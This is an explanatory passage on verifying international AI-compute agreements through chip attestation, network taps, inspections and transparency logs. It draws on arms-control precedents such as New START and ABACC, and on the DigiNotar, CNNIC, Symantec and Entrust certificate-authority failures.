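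Finally, the device gives only a yes or no, such as a green or red light, since even a device that works as intended could reveal too much by displaying its measurements. The states also have to agree on the questions in advance, because an inspector who could ask a thousand yes-or-no questions could learn a great deal.

### How many copies to take apart

Suppose the states build 1,000 copies, one of them doctors 50, and the other takes 60 apart. The first copy is sound with probability 950/1,000, the second with probability 949/999, and so on. The chance that all 60 are sound is

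(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (891/941) ≈ 4.2%,

so the chance of finding at least one doctored copy is about 96%. With only ten doctored copies it falls to 46%, and the checking state would have to take apart about 260 copies to raise it to 95%. With one doctored copy, the chance is 6%.

This calculation assumes that the laboratory recognises every doctored copy it opens. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of catching the state that doctored 50 falls from 96% to about 79%. A laboratory can't fully examine a modern chip, so it may miss doctored copies of any device that contains one.

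The choice also has to be random for both sides. Each state can seal a number in an envelope, and the two can then open the envelopes together and use the sum to select the copies. Neither can steer the result without knowing the other's number. They should open the envelopes only after all the copies are finished, because a state that knew the choice earlier could doctor only the copies that would go into use.

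Random selection is weak protection against spying, because a spy may need only one doctored copy. The state that owns the site should therefore also control every cable and radio signal that leaves the building.

### New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Every six months, the two states exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers. They also notified each other when any of these moved or changed status. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier that inspectors could compare with the lists.

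Each state could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors named the base only after they had arrived in the country. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose and could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors could still count them.

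Inspectors sampled only one missile per visit. If a state had misreported 5% of its missiles, ten random picks would have had about a 40% chance of including a misreported one, and thirty picks over three years about a 79% chance. By early 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, Russia barred inspectors from its bases, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to *APEC Summit* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the United States, Russia and China pledged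 in November 2026 to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

New START's methods suit chips quite well. A GPU's device key is a better identifier than a number on a missile, and surprise visits would work against an owner who moves servers around. But each state agreed only to let the other count its missiles, and a count of chips would not show what they were computing. Inspections also ended, leaving each state with little besides satellites and spies, which can find a missile silo more easily than a forbidden training run.

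### The UK–Norway trials

Checking that an object is a nuclear warhead is closer to checking what a chip computes, because the owner has to prove something about the object without revealing its design. The United Kingdom and Norway began working on this together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors learn how its warheads work.

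In their first large exercise, in Norway in June 2009, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the state dismantling a weapon and Britons playing the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and the inspectors used seals, tags and photographs to track it through dismantlement.

British and Norwegian engineers also jointly designed an "information barrier", a radiation detector in a closed box whose electronics compare the reading with an agreed standard and show only a red or green light. To address the question of who handles the box last, they built several so that the inspectors could choose some at random to examine. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how much access a host could give inspectors at a sensitive site.

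The exercises showed that a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one could design such equipment together and agree on how to use it. They are weaker evidence of what would happen between enemies, because Britain and Norway are allies and neither was trying to cheat. The seals proved only that nobody had swapped the object after the hosts presented it. The inspectors needed another reason to believe it had been a weapon when it was presented. A chip inspector has the same problem with the first list of chips an owner declares.

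### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have run a working system of mutual inspection since the early 1990s. Each had enriched uranium in a secret programme that worried the other. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites in 1987, and in 1991 the two countries created ABACC, an agency in Rio de Janeiro that accounts for their nuclear material.

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most of these inspectors work for their own country's nuclear bodies and join ABACC for a particular inspection, so each country keeps experts who know the other's plants. Each country also has a reason to treat visiting inspectors well, because its own inspectors will soon visit the other. The commission that runs the agency has two members from each country, so neither side can outvote the other.

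The IAEA inspects the same sites and draws its own conclusions, which gives other governments a reason to believe the results. Without the IAEA's inspections, they might suspect the two neighbours of covering for each other.

ABACC has lasted more than three decades, through several changes of government and an economic crisis in each country. But Argentina and Brazil had largely stopped competing over nuclear weapons before they created it, whereas the United States and China are still competing over AI. The presidents' visits, which came four years before the agency, may be easier to copy than the agency itself.

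### Three designs for chips

Published designs for checking a rival's chips differ mainly in how much each state has to trust hardware that the other made.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: security features in the AI chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, so a hidden flaw in a chip would not make the whole system fail.

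The first layer depends most on the chipmaker. In a Chinese data centre full of NVIDIA GPUs, China would fear a backdoor, as it already does with the H20, while the United States would have some reason to trust the GPUs' reports. With Huawei chips, the positions would be reversed. One remedy would be to scan a chip's layout and compare it with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. They also warn that existing chips may be too insecure and need replacing.

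Taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because both states can vet them, and they could work with either company's chips. For example, the checking state would use power sensors to estimate the total computing done at a site, then subtract the computing used by the jobs the owner declared. If the site did 100 units of work and the declared jobs account for only 80, the owner has to explain the other 20. A small set of chips that both states guard would rerun parts of the declared jobs to check whether the owner described them correctly.

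The last three layers could start soonest, since interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The second design is flexHEG, Petrie and colleagues' sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor. The same processor could in principle guard either an NVIDIA or a Huawei chip, so China would not have to rely on NVIDIA's account of what its GPU was doing. But both companies would have to redesign their products around the processor, and both states would have to trust it. If they couldn't, each state could put its own processor in the enclosure, at extra cost.

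*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, assumes that the states will never agree on such a chip. It treats any processor as untrustworthy unless the state relying on it made it at home. Its system is meant to work with AI hardware already in use and to be ready in weeks or months.

The check would work like this in a Chinese data centre:

1. Simple taps copy the traffic between the servers and compute a hash of each piece, which would expose any later change.
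2. The United States receives the signed hashes. China keeps the data.
3. Later, the United States picks some of the hashes at random, and China has to load the matching data into a sealed evaluation room with no connection to outside networks.
4. Computers in the room check that the data match the hashes and that the work obeyed the rules.
5. Only an answer in a form agreed beforehand leaves the room.

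The taps are fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram. Ideally, several taps from different supply chains would hash the same traffic so that the two states could compare the results. Each state could sign the hashes from its own taps with its own key, and neither would need NVIDIA's or Huawei's root key. To guard against leaks, China would get a copy of everything the American device sends.

Random checks can have a high chance of catching violations even when the sample is small. Suppose China runs a million jobs, of which 1,000 break the rules. If the United States checks 0.1% of all the jobs, it has a 63% chance of picking at least one forbidden job. If it checks 0.5%, the chance is over 99%. The draft argues that these odds are enough to deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, as long as the state would likely lose more from being caught than it would gain from cheating.

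| Design | Who makes the parts | Who holds the keys | NVIDIA on one side, Huawei on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the AI chip | NVIDIA or Huawei | The chipmaker, unless it hands them over | Each state distrusts the other's chipmaker |
| FlexHEG | A jointly supervised factory makes the guarantee processor | Several states together | One design for both, if both companies redesign their products |
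| Low-trust taps | Each state makes the processors it relies on | Each state, for its own devices | The brand matters little to the taps |

The low-trust design seems the best match for the United States and China, because each would keep its own supply chain and keys. But it replaces trust in chips with guards, cameras and inspections, which can also fail. An attacker could build a replica of the whole system and practise on it in secret. The brand of chip would also still matter in the evaluation room. Different chips can round numbers differently, so the room might need Huawei chips to reproduce a Huawei job exactly. To address this, the draft proposes letting untrusted chips do the heavy computing while small trusted devices compare the results.

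The draft aims for a cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. It is an early proposal that asks engineers and diplomats to find its mistakes, so these targets are not estimates from a working system.

### When an alarm is disputed

Suppose the United States asks for one hour of records from a data centre in China, and the data don't match the hash from the American tap. China may have altered the data to hide a training run, but it's also possible that a cosmic ray flipped a bit or that the software mishandled an unusual file. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns against excusing every mismatch as a malfunction, which could let a state cheat and blame an error, and against treating every mismatch as a violation, which would soon destroy the agreement through false alarms. With a million checks a day, an innocent error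 rate of one in a million would produce about 365 false alarms a year.

A second tap would narrow down the cause. Suppose a Chinese tap hashed the same traffic:

- If China's record matches neither tap, the fault is probably in the record, and China has to explain it.
- If the record matches only the American tap, the Chinese tap has probably failed, because China gains nothing by contradicting its own record.
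- If the record matches only the Chinese tap, either the American tap has failed or China has altered both its tap and its record.

In the third case, the evidence leaves the two states disagreeing, and the result depends on the rule they have chosen.

Rival states could each run their own verifier on the same evidence. If China passed a site and the United States failed it, neither could block the other's conclusion, but they could compare their work step by step to find where the two verifiers diverged. This rule never produces a deadlock over the evidence, but it never produces a shared finding either, so the United States might announce a violation and leave the agreement while China insisted there had been none.

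The United States and China could instead require both signatures on every result. A finding against China would then be very persuasive because China had signed it, but China would probably refuse to sign for the same reason. The United States could also refuse to sign a passing result, making an honest site look guilty. Because either state could block a result alone, blocking would be almost twice as likely as with one signer, and more likely still in a crisis.

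A third party could break the deadlock, for example by testing the American tap in front of both sides and reporting whether it worked. Both states would have to accept the third party as competent and neutral, which may be hard when most of the expertise is in the United States, China and their close partners. The third party would also have to see some evidence, so China might worry about leaks. New START had no such third party, and its disputes went to a commission of the two governments that could discuss them but had no power to decide them.

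| Rule | A disputed alarm leads to | How a cheat could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verifiers, same evidence | Two conclusions | Claim that its own verifier found nothing |
| Both must sign | No result | Refuse to sign |
| Third party decides | One result, perhaps late | Delay the appointment, or put pressure on the third party |

The states could use each rule where it does the least harm. Separate verifiers are best for routine checks, because each state will judge the other for itself anyway. Requiring both states to sign makes sense before anyone changes the approved software or opens a sealed device, since a delay there does little harm. A third party should answer only narrow technical questions, such as whether a tap was broken, and leave the two governments to decide how to respond.

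The states should also agree on the steps and deadlines before the first alarm. In the example, China might have two days to produce the record again and a week to let both sides test the American tap. If the tap works, China would have to give inspectors wider access to records from around that hour. China should lose the benefit of the doubt if it misses a deadline, and the United States should have to withdraw the alarm if its tap turns out to be faulty. Meanwhile, the data centre keeps running and both states keep their copies of the hashes.

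### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The United States and China are still far from inspecting each other's chips. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

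After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither statement, as quoted, mentions verification or chips.

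The incident channel depends on each government reporting its own problems. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides also need a deadline for reports and consequences for not filing them.

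Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

When Xi met Trump on 19 November, he called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor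 compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The Taiwanese news group UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether the round took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

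The incident channel could still help with verification later. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, and those staff could also handle the first questions about a disputed alarm. The two governments could prepare by jointly testing a few taps on a small cluster with no secret work on it. Both would then learn how often the equipment raises false alarms before either relies on it to accuse the other.

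## How web certificate failures led to public logs, and what logs offer chip verification

Any of the verifiers considered so far could pass a chip that should fail, hide the mistake or lose control of a key. Choosing carefully makes this less likely, but outsiders still need a way to find out when it happens. The companies that issue certificates vouching for websites can fail in the same ways. Several failed badly after 2010, and browser makers responded by requiring them to publicly log the certificates they issue.

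### One list of issuers for every website

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate that ties the bank's web address to a public key. A company called a certificate authority, or issuer, has signed the certificate. Each browser relies on a list of issuers' root certificates and accepts any website certificate that leads back to one of them. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of issuers at about 600 in 2011.

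Any of the 600 issuers could issue a certificate for any web address. An attacker who took over the weakest issuer could therefore impersonate a bank that had never dealt with that issuer, and the bank couldn't protect itself by choosing a careful one.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate issuer whose customers included the government. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack on it for the security firm Fox-IT. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that managed certificates on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. On 19 July, staff repaired a broken routine test, which then found certificates missing from the company's records. They revoked the ones they could identify and thought they had contained the problem. ENISA criticises DigiNotar for not promptly telling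 its customers or the authorities.

The staff had missed a certificate for Google's web addresses, and an attacker used it for weeks to intercept traffic from people who thought they were connected to Google. The investigators counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On 28 August, a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted a warning that Chrome had shown him when he tried to open Gmail. Chrome rejected the certificate, even though it had passed the standard checks, because Google had built in an extra check for its own certificates.

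An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year before the intrusion. The company kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder could use any key that staff had left active without stealing it. DigiNotar also kept its logs on the servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder altered them. The investigators found 531 false certificates but couldn't be sure there were no others, so, as ENISA explains, browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had issued.

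Dutch government websites needed time to change issuers, so Microsoft delayed its block in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*). On 3 September, the government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations to manage the move to other issuers, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. DigiNotar's operators had revoked most of its remaining public certificates by 1 November, about nine weeks after the Gmail user's warning.

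### CNNIC, 2015

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) ran a certificate issuer under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that later summoned NVIDIA over the H20. In March 2015, CNNIC gave an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, a test certificate that let MCS issue certificates for any website. The contract limited MCS to its own addresses, but nothing in the certificate enforced this. MCS put the certificate's key in a firewall that inspects encrypted traffic by impersonating the sites people visit, and the firewall issued certificates for Google's addresses.

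Google learned of these certificates on 20 March (Langley, *Maintaining digital certificate security*, 2015). Google and CNNIC both believed that nobody had used them outside MCS's test network. But CNNIC's published rules made no provision for such a certificate, and *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, calls CNNIC's conduct "egregious". Mozilla adds that an audit might have missed the certificate because it was valid for only 23 days and auditors could sample as few as 3% of an issuer's certificates each quarter.

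On 1 April, 12 days after learning of the certificates, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting CNNIC. For a limited time, Chrome would still accept certificates CNNIC had already issued, if they were on a published list. Mozilla rejected CNNIC certificates dated 1 April or later. CNNIC set the dates itself and could have backdated new certificates, so Mozilla planned to publish a similar list and treat any unlisted certificate as grounds for further action.

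CNNIC's *Declaration* (2015) called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible". A critic could have pointed to Trustwave, an American issuer that had knowingly sold a company two certificates for intercepting traffic on its internal network. Mozilla blocked those certificates in 2012 but took no action against Trustwave itself. In Mozilla's defence, it warned every issuer after that case, and CNNIC replied that it had never given such a certificate to an outsider. Mozilla let CNNIC reapply from April 2016, but later removed CNNIC's root certificates altogether, as Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* records.

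### Symantec and Entrust

Symantec sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign and Thawte. In 2015, the new public logs showed that it had issued a certificate for a Google address without a request from Google, as SecurityWeek reported. Symantec said it had issued 23 test certificates without the address owners' knowledge. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) says the company found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164.

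In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list pointed out more questionable certificates. Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Browser makers agreed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, which are listed in Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Google scheduled the last stage for October 2018, 21 months after the post. Meanwhile, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to another issuer, DigiCert, which built a replacement system for Symantec's customers.

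Entrust lost its place as a trusted certificate issuer in 2024 without a break-in. Issuers have to publish reports of their own mistakes, and Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google announced its decision on 27 June and set a cut-off of 12 November. Apple and Mozilla set theirs for later in November, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024), Entrust's chief executive expressed disappointment but accepted that the company had to improve.

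Certificates Entrust had issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, at most 398 days after issue under the rules then in force. Each certificate carried a date signed by the operator of a public log, so Google didn't have to trust Entrust's dates, whereas Mozilla had trusted CNNIC's.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Engineers at Google, including Langley, published the design for these logs in 2013 under the name Certificate Transparency. A transparency log is a public record to which its operator can add entries, but from which it can't remove or change any without detection. The process has six steps:

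1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer submits a draft of it to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed and dated promise to add the draft within a set time, usually 24 hours. The issuer attaches these promises to the certificate, and Chrome rejects certificates that don't have enough of them.
3. The operator computes a hash of every entry, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. It signs this top hash together with the number of entries.
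4. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. Anyone can then recompute the top hash and compare it with the signed one.
5. When the log has grown, the operator supplies a few hashes to prove that the old list forms the beginning of the new one. It can't do this if it has removed or altered an entry.
6. Monitors read the new entries and look for certificates that nobody should have issued. A company can search for its own addresses or pay a service to do so.

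The proofs are small even for a very large log. With 10 million entries, the tree has 24 levels of pairing, because 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ about 16.8 million. A proof that an entry is in the log therefore needs at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes each:

24 × 32 = 768 bytes.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one more hash.

A log can expose a bad certificate but doesn't stop anyone from using it. If browsers had required logging in 2011, Google might have found DigiNotar's false certificate within a day or two instead of seven weeks, but the attacker could still have intercepted traffic until Google acted. Someone also has to check the log for bad certificates. Google does this for its own addresses, but a small charity may never do it.

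A dishonest operator could show the victim a log that contains the false certificate and show everyone else a log without it. Each version would pass the checks above. Observers can detect the fraud by comparing the top hashes they have received, because two different signed hashes for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine by countersigning each top hash.

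A log can also fail when its operator is honest. In 2021, a single flipped bit, probably from a hardware fault, corrupted one of DigiCert's logs. DigiCert couldn't correct the error without contradicting a top hash it had already signed, so the log stopped accepting new certificates. Issuers could keep issuing certificates because they had other logs. A chip regime should likewise have at least two logs with different operators.

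### What to log about chips

| Entry | Public or hash only | Who has a reason to monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware and its reference values | Public | Chip owners, importing states, security researchers |
| Root certificates and changes of key holder | Public | Every verifier, and the other key holders |
| Licence rules | Public | Owners and their governments |
| Each chip's public key | Hash only | The chipmaker |
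| Individual results | Hash only | The owner, a second verifier |
| Locations and timings | Hash only | The owner, a second verifier |

NVIDIA signs its reference values, but a signature alone wouldn't stop it from giving different values to different verifiers. If every verifier rejected firmware that wasn't in the public log, NVIDIA couldn't give one country a harmful version without adding an entry that everyone could see, though a laboratory would still have to examine the code to tell whether it was harmful.

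The chipmaker has the best reason to monitor the hashes of chips' public keys. It can compute the hash for every chip it has made and check the log for any others. If a thief used its root key to certify a chip that didn't exist, the extra hash would stand out, much as Symantec's unrequested certificate did. But anyone could count the entries and learn how many chips the company produces.

Hashing gives less privacy for short, predictable information. Suppose a verifier logs the hash of a chip's serial number, the date and a pass or fail. A million chips checked daily for a year have only 730 million possible entries. A rival that had the serial numbers could hash every possible entry on a laptop within minutes and compare the hashes with the log to learn every result. The verifier should therefore add a long random number to each result before hashing it, and give that number to the chip's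 owner. The owner can reveal it in a dispute to prove what the verifier recorded.

Anyone reading the log could still count the results to learn how many chips a country uses. To prevent this, the verifier could combine each day's results in its own hash tree and log only the top hash. For a million chips, an owner would need a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to confirm that a chip's result was included. The verifier should enter a result for every chip on its register, including those that didn't reply, so that it can't hide a failure by leaving the chip out.

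On the web, a company harmed by a false certificate can find it by reading the log. A false pass for a chip harms the exporting government or the rival state, but neither can read a hashed result. The chip's owner can, but gained from the false pass and won't report it. The licence or agreement should therefore let that government or state, or a second verifier acting for it, pick some of the hashes at random and see the full evidence behind them.

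Some of the rules may also need to be kept secret. If smugglers know that the regulator ignores up to three days of silence from chips, they can use that time to move them. The regulator could log a hash of such thresholds and publish the thresholds a year later, so that outsiders could check that it hadn't changed them to favor someone.

### Standards and existing logs

In a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is extending public logs from website certificates to signed statements about any product. A chipmaker could sign a statement that a certain measurement belongs to firmware version 5.2, and a laboratory could sign another saying that it had examined that version. The log's operator would check that each signer was allowed to register statements, and would then add each statement to the log and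 return a receipt. A verifier could later check a statement and its receipt without contacting the log.

The receipt proves that someone made the statement and can't secretly withdraw it, but not that the statement is true. SCITT would give the chipmaker, the laboratory and the regulator a common format for their records, but they would still have to agree on which statements a chip needs to pass.

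Apple already logs software in this way for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from iPhones on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the measurements of each software release in a transparency log, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose attested measurements appear there. Researchers can download and examine the software. Apple makes the chips, runs the servers and keeps the log, so a government that distrusted Apple would want someone else to keep a copy of the log. Google has a similar log of system images for its Pixel phones, which lets owners check that they have the same software as everyone else.

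These examples suggest that a chipmaker could log its firmware without changing the chips. NVIDIA could start with the reference values it already hosts.

### Who could expel a chip verifier?

Public logs had a strong effect because browser makers could punish the issuers that the logs exposed. A website can get a certificate from another issuer, often within hours, so a browser can reject one issuer without shutting out that issuer's customers for long. An owner of 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs can't ask another company to replace the certificates built into them. If a regulator rejected NVIDIA's root key, every NVIDIA chip would fail verification, including those of owners who had done nothing wrong.

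The web had a milder version of this problem. ENISA noted in 2011 that Comodo, another issuer that attackers had breached, had about a quarter of the world market, and that such a company might be "too large to fail". NVIDIA's position is stronger because it certifies all of its own chips. A government is even harder to expel. A company in Malaysia that is unhappy with BIS can't get a US licence from another agency.

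The web's arrangement also gives a few companies much power. Google was a victim of Symantec's test certificates, investigated them and helped to decide the punishment, while running its own certificate business. The system has no independent court where an expelled issuer can appeal. The main safeguards are that Mozilla discusses cases in public and that each browser maker decides for itself. A chip agreement that let one party expel a verifier would need a proper appeals process.

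### Penalties short of expulsion

Browser makers and the Dutch government have also used measures that a chip regulator could adapt:

| Precedent on the web | Equivalent for chips | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla limited the French government's issuer to French addresses after an office used its certificate to intercept traffic in 2013 | Let a verifier judge only chips in its own country | A register showing where each chip should be |
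| Google rejected Entrust certificates logged after a set date | Reject a chipmaker's new chips or firmware, but accept those already logged | A log with trustworthy dates |
| DigiCert took over Symantec's certificate business | Move the checking service to another operator | Copies of the data, and a contract that allows the transfer |
| The Dutch government ran DigiNotar during the move to other issuers | Put the vendor's service under public management | Legal authority and trained staff |

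The Entrust method seems the most useful against a sole chipmaker. If NVIDIA hid the theft of its root key, a regulator could keep accepting chips logged before the theft but reject newer ones until NVIDIA had set up a new root key and outsiders had audited it. Existing data centres would keep running, while NVIDIA would lose sales that depended on attestation. This would not work if every existing chip had the same hidden flaw, and the regulator would have to rely on inspections, electricity meters and other evidence that doesn't come from the chips.

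A second verifier is the better answer when the checking service has failed. It should receive the same reports from the start and repeat some of the checks, so it can take over without the first verifier's help. The licence or treaty should name the second verifier and specify when its results replace the first verifier's. The second verifier can't replace the chipmaker, which would still supply the reference values.

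A government that acts as verifier is unlikely to accept permanent expulsion, but it might agree in advance to be suspended while the second verifier checks the evidence. Its new results would have no effect during the suspension. An exporting government could still refuse to sell more chips, so the suspension would protect an owner from a false accusation only if the contract also protected deliveries already promised.

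### A replacement plan agreed beforehand

The plan for removing a verifier should start from events that anyone can confirm, such as signing two different top hashes for the same number of entries, passing firmware that wasn't in the log, or hiding the theft of a key for more than three days. Google said it removed Symantec because it had lost confidence in Symantec's systems. Rival states would be unwise to use such a loose test, because either could declare a loss of confidence whenever relations worsened.

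Exact triggers would miss a slow decline like Entrust's, which Google judged from the pattern of failures over six years. The parties could therefore add a yearly review, in which a panel examines a verifier's published mistakes and can recommend replacing the verifier. The verifier should have a chance to reply and a deadline for fixing the problems.

The plan must also set how long to keep accepting results from a verifier that has failed. Microsoft's extra week gave the Dutch government time to replace its certificates, but anyone in the Netherlands who hadn't installed the update manually remained exposed to the false certificates. A chip agreement could allow a similar delay for hospitals or other essential services, while requiring video checks or visits during the delay. The agreement should specify who may request a delay and how long it can last.

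Replacing Symantec took 21 months even though its customers could choose from many other certificate issuers. ICANN needed an extra year to replace its root key for the first time, though no rival was trying to obstruct it. A plan to replace a chip verifier in a few weeks is credible only if the replacement is already checking the same chips.
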